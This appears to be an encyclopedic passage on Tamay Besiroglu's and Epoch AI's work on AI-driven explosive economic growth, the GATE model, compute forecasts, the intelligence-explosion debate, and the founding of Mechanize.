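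Falling hardware prices have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that these prices halve every 2.5 years, so a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computation would delay the result by only about eight years. Their assumption that AI software will ever match the brain's efficiency is harder to check.

Partial automation could also make growth explosive for a while, even if some tasks always needed people. Erdil and Besiroglu treat output as a combination of many tasks, where ρ sets how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is negative, the tasks people still do limit how much automating the others can raise output, and a more negative ρ tightens this limit.

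Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot do. Erdil and Besiroglu assume unlimited input on all the others, so that only the remaining tasks limit output. If everyone moves to those tasks, each gets 1/f times as many workers as before, and output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the increase is a factor of 0.1^(−2), or 100. Moving the workers accounts for a factor of ten, and removing the limits on the automated tasks accounts for another factor of ten. For growth to average 30% a year, the whole increase would have to happen within about 17 years.

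The result depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited input. In the same model, output would rise 53-fold if AI raised the input on each automated task 100-fold, but only tenfold if AI raised it tenfold. When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote the paper, they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They consider this argument less robust than the other two.

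### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely", which they define as a 10% to 33% chance, that regulation will prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict large training runs or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the economic and military gains would be so large that controls would resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed proliferation without stopping it. They also point to England, which failed to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about rules on its use at home, such as a legal requirement for human judges, which would raise f directly.

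Land and energy could also run short, since investment cannot create more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu again think it "unlikely" that this would prevent explosive growth. By their figures, sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy people use, and buildings and cities cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would use up the remaining habitable land in about 16 years. These limits therefore allow a short period of explosive growth but not a long one.

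People may also want some things only from other people. Spectators still watch human chess players, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the formula for partial automation to consumers' preferences. They think people would insist on human work for 5% to 10% of tasks, and that output could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. With less favourable values, f = 0.25 and ρ = −2, output rises only eightfold, which would have to happen within eight years for growth to average 30% a year. They think it "very unlikely" (1% to 10%) that this preference would prevent explosive growth. They add that military strength or energy use could still grow explosively if measured output did not, but this does not support their claim, which they define in terms of output.

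Erdil and Besiroglu rate five objections "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. If the nine objections were independent, there would be a 9% to 57% chance that none of them prevented it. They argue that the objections are correlated, because AI capable enough to get around one bottleneck would probably get around others. Their estimate of roughly even odds of explosive growth depends partly on that judgement.

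### The GATE model

Epoch AI later built a simulation that links investment in AI to automation and growth. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and six colleagues described it in *GATE* (2025). The paper's credit appendix says that Erdil started the project, built the prototype and was central to developing the main theoretical ideas. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economic model. Besiroglu coordinated the project and contributed to the writing.

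GATE has three modules:

- The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. Better hardware improves only newly bought chips, while better software improves all of them. Expanding quickly costs more per chip.
- The automation module splits effective compute between training and running AI. More training compute raises the share of tasks AI can do. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers" on those tasks.
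- The economic module combines human and digital workers with capital to produce output. An imaginary planner then divides output between consumption and investment to give households the most valuable consumption over time.

In GATE, part of the output is reinvested in chips and AI research, which automates more tasks and raises output again. The model holds productivity outside AI constant, because letting it rise could make consumption infinite and the planner's problem very hard to solve. Growth therefore comes from adding AI workers and automating more tasks, without the general speed-up in research that drives the accelerating growth Erdil and Besiroglu describe.

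In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025) call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when the share is between 50% and 70%. With the default ρ of −0.65, the formula for partial automation implies that automating 30% of tasks raises total labour input at most 2.5-fold, so growth this fast is possible only if the automation happens within a few years.

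Such rapid automation requires huge investment. The default planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres and suggest that the world may be investing too little. The gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model, since actual investment never followed its default path.

Three optional settings make the simulation's projections more conservative. One assumes that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, another makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and the third prevents workers from moving to new tasks. With all three on, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive only near full automation. The first two together reduce initial AI investment, but only to about 15% of world output.

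None of these settings changes the assumption that every task becomes automatable with enough compute. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, competition between companies and the cost of robots, and it treats physical and mental tasks alike. Users can include land and natural resources, but by default these have no effect on output. In Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the team advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

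### Economists who expect slower growth

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, debated Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection* in 2023. They defined explosive growth more strictly, as at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65% if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy's main evidence is that US growth stayed near 2% a year through the twentieth century, even as machines took over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation, and people moved to other jobs. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes around them, while AI as capable as a person could take over many tasks at once.

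Under the formula for partial automation, steady growth in the past is consistent with either steady or accelerating growth in the future. With ρ = −1 and unlimited input on automated tasks, automating 1% of the original tasks each year raises output by 2% when the human share falls from 100% to 99%, by 4% when it falls from 50% to 49%, and by 31% when it falls from 8% to 7%. But if machines each year take over 1% of the tasks people still do, growth stays at 2% forever. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast the last tasks will be automated.

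Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.7 points. These well-known low forecasts don't cover what would happen if AI could do nearly all work later in the century.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, productivity growth in the US private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. They attribute this to machines improving much faster than people, which means that most of the gain comes from giving machines more tasks.

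They then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over both production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. In both cases, the tasks still done by humans, which they call weak links, hold growth back, and the explosion comes only when machines take over the last of them. The faster scenario falls within Erdil and Besiroglu's deadline of 2100.

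Jones and Tonetti also question how Erdil and Besiroglu chose ρ. The range, −1.2 to −0.14, comes from estimates of how easily US companies substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from how easily one task substitutes for another, because companies can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. The estimates therefore overstate how easily tasks substitute for one another. The true ρ could be more negative, and the jump from partial automation smaller.

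Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary. To measure how many tasks companies had automated each year, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

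## Forecasts of AI automation and the departure from Epoch

Growth models can describe an economy in which AI does nearly all human work, but they cannot predict when that will happen. Besiroglu has publicly forecast the timing since 2022, often alongside Matthew Barnett or Ege Erdil, whose dates differ from his.

### The 2022 bet

In spring 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by a set date:

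- A model scores above 80% on every task in MMLU.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or with hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test.
- An AI system wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
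- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for January 2026, or 3:1 odds in their own favour for January 2030. A user called Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500.

At 3:1 odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet. Some commenters therefore objected that the offer didn't contradict the 30% claim. Barnett replied that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI transforming the economy.

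Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, years before either deadline, and both paid. In a retrospective, Barnett wrote that they had made poor predictions on almost every item. Only the prediction about a dishwashing robot still seemed sound to him. When he finally looked through the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. He also noticed that training compute was doubling every six months and would easily pass their threshold if the trend lasted another three and a half years. Besiroglu had helped measure that trend earlier the same year.

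Barnett also moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. He made clear that he was not speaking for Besiroglu.

### How large training runs could get by 2030

Besiroglu next worked on a hardware forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024). Jaime Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade, and estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

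| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, network of US data centres | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | no fixed supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

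Latency is the delay when some calculations in a training run have to wait for others. Adding chips doesn't remove it. Developers can process more text at each step instead, but beyond a certain amount the extra text helps less and less.

The team judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030. They expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

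Their power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by two and longer training by three, for a combined factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were using about 20 gigawatts on average.

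The low estimates for power, chips and data are all below 2 × 10²⁹, so any of the three could still prevent a run of that size. At 20 tokens per parameter, for example, such a run would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the low estimate for data. The forecast covers only what is technically possible, and developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to reach that scale.

*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, still forecast continued growth. But chip supply has grown more slowly than training compute. According to October 2026 data in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs can grow faster than chip supply only if they use a rising share of the chips or last longer.

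### When AI could do all remote work

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil for an episode titled *AGI is still 30 years away*. He asked when AI would be able to replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, meaning AI that can do everything a person can do remotely. Besiroglu suggested shortening Erdil's forecast "by five years or by 20%", either of which gives a date of about 2040.

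Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained about one major ability for every three orders of magnitude of growth in training compute. Over the past decade, he said, compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then perhaps to reason abstractly, write code and do mathematics. He thought AI might still lack several other abilities, such as staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as people do. But he expected only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, AI would gain about one more major ability in that time.

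The figures are rough. Epoch AI's long-run growth rate of 4.4-fold a year gives between six and seven orders of magnitude in a decade. Nine or ten orders of magnitude fits better with the 13 years since AlexNet, which Besiroglu also mentioned as a starting point. If six or seven orders of magnitude produced three abilities, the remaining growth would produce nearly two more instead of one. The count of abilities is also a matter of judgement, since counting coding and mathematics separately would give a faster rate.

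Patel objected that turning a text predictor into a chatbot, or teaching it to reason, had recently taken only about 1% more compute, and asked why acting independently should be harder. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. In 2015, developers would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of text and much more efficient ways of running a large model. He thought independent action might look just as simple in a few years, after similar groundwork.

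He also warned against judging AI by the abilities that impress us in people. Chess and advanced mathematics are recent in evolutionary terms, so evolution has done little to make people good at them, and machines catch up quickly. People find movement and perception easy because evolution has refined them for much longer, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. A person who wins programming contests is probably a good engineer, but Besiroglu thought the link was weaker in AI. His example was OpenAI's o3-mini, which he considered perhaps the best model at contest problems but not the most useful for writing code.

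### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. Besiroglu told Patel that the term was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more power, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and growth depended on all of them. He likewise expects better reasoning to be only one cause of an economic boom, alongside new supply chains and inventions in other industries.

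That argument is about AI's effect on the economy and does not rule out very fast improvement in AI software inside a few laboratories. Besiroglu's doubts about such improvement come from his work on the returns to research.

In the growth models, the growth rate of productivity (A) is proportional to I^λ/A^φ, where I is research input. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A, and

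growth rate of A ∝ A^λ/A^φ = A^(λ − φ)

Progress therefore accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/φ, are above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves its play and how many tests they run. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but doesn't rule out a value above it. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, their median estimates were above 1, but not significantly so. Each of those estimates relied on a single average rate of progress.

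The formula also assumes that research needs only thinking. In a summary of the paper, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the team warned that the case would be weaker if researchers also needed large amounts of compute for experiments. Besiroglu gave Patel three reasons to think they do:

- Software and hardware have improved at similar rates, and algorithmic progress in AI sped up when compute did.
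- Most new algorithms come from laboratories with many chips.
- Several major advances, including the transformer and Chinchilla's scaling law, were about using hardware better.

Patel replied that these patterns don't prove that compute caused the progress. He cited a survey in which AI researchers expected to make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the compute, which would mean that progress rises only with about the cube root of compute. Erdil answered that one researcher with less compute still benefits from everyone else's experiments, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has a thirtieth of the compute. Besiroglu agreed that the data were poor.

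Patel also pointed out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Whether this removes the bottleneck depends on how large the experiments have to be. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers could largely replace compute. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, researchers could hardly replace it at all. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale supports the second assumption.

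Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the best case against Besiroglu's view. It argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, laboratories could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress could then become much faster, even if r were below 1 and the pace later slowed.

The most detailed recent estimate gives close to even odds of a lasting acceleration. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that such an acceleration requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less compute. Otherwise, research would be held back by the tasks left to people or by having to spread the same compute over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over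 tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations.

Besiroglu's main objection concerns compute for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out, so the 49% figure does not address it. The result depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Besiroglu and his co-authors had tried to measure. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

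Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examined whether such a loop is already sustaining itself. They calculated that, for it to do so, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think the figure has been rising.

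Besiroglu's position also depends on his long timeline. Patel asked how likely an explosion driven by software alone would be if AGI arrived in 2027, and Besiroglu said "quite high". With so little time to add compute, better software would have to account for much of the progress.

### The forecasts compared with events

Besiroglu told Patel that revenue was one thing that could change his mind about his forecast for 2040. He gave OpenAI about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue and said that this would not change his view much, but that something like $500 billion would. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

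The combined figure is a fifth of the amount Besiroglu named for OpenAI alone. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd estimates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and has been growing at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. At those rates, the two companies' combined revenue would pass $500 billion between spring and late summer 2027. OpenAI alone would take longer, because its revenue has been growing only three- to fourfold a year.

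Besiroglu's other main test was whether AI could download a video game released after the AI's training data ended, with no guides online, and play it to the end. This would require long memory, vision, planning and action together, and high scores in mathematics or coding don't show that AI can do it.

On such benchmarks, most forecasters were too cautious, as Barnett and Besiroglu had been in 2022. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Because Besiroglu's forecast assumes a wide gap between benchmarks and ordinary work, evidence from inside AI companies is a better test of it.

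In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In 2025, Erdil had doubted that AI was speeding up research much, but METR's findings are strong evidence that it now is.

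The finding is harder to reconcile with Besiroglu's emphasis on compute, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But Anthropic's compute was not fixed during this period, so the result does not show that software could keep accelerating without more compute.

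Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica notes, it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Besiroglu had similarly said in his interview with Patel that models could solve a problem once someone had separated it from its messy context, but were poor at judging which directions were worth pursuing. Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show whether models have overcome that weakness.

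### Mechanize and Epoch's independence

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced their company, Mechanize, in April 2025. It builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data in which AI models can practise office work, with the eventual aim of automating every job. In the announcement, the founders said that current models' weaknesses include handling long tasks, acting independently and understanding images. Besiroglu had told Patel that models lacked largely the same abilities, so the company is trying to bring forward the event he had placed around 2040.

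In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reported that Besiroglu defended Mechanize by arguing that full automation would bring explosive growth and higher living standards. He said wages could rise because people would be more valuable in work that AI cannot do, and that if wages fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The argument about wages works only while such jobs remain, and Mechanize aims to eliminate them. After that, people without property would depend on welfare.

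Holly Elmore, who heads the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the move as near confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been feeding directly into the work of leading AI developers. The founders' new jobs are weak evidence for that, since people who wanted to slow AI down also used the same public data. Besiroglu had earlier answered a similar concern about a study of how long training runs should last. He wrote that the findings would hardly help developers, who already trained for close to the best length, but gave the public reason to think that nobody would secretly train a powerful model for years.

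The suspicion was stronger because of a dispute a few months earlier. Epoch AI had created FrontierMath with OpenAI funding but did not disclose this until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record score on it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was paying. Besiroglu admitted in January 2025 that Epoch AI should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

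Sevilla, who had founded Epoch AI with Besiroglu, responded to criticism over Mechanize by saying the institute's staff held a range of views on AI risk. He had become more sceptical of the risk himself, but said he wanted the research to be useful to people who disagreed with him.
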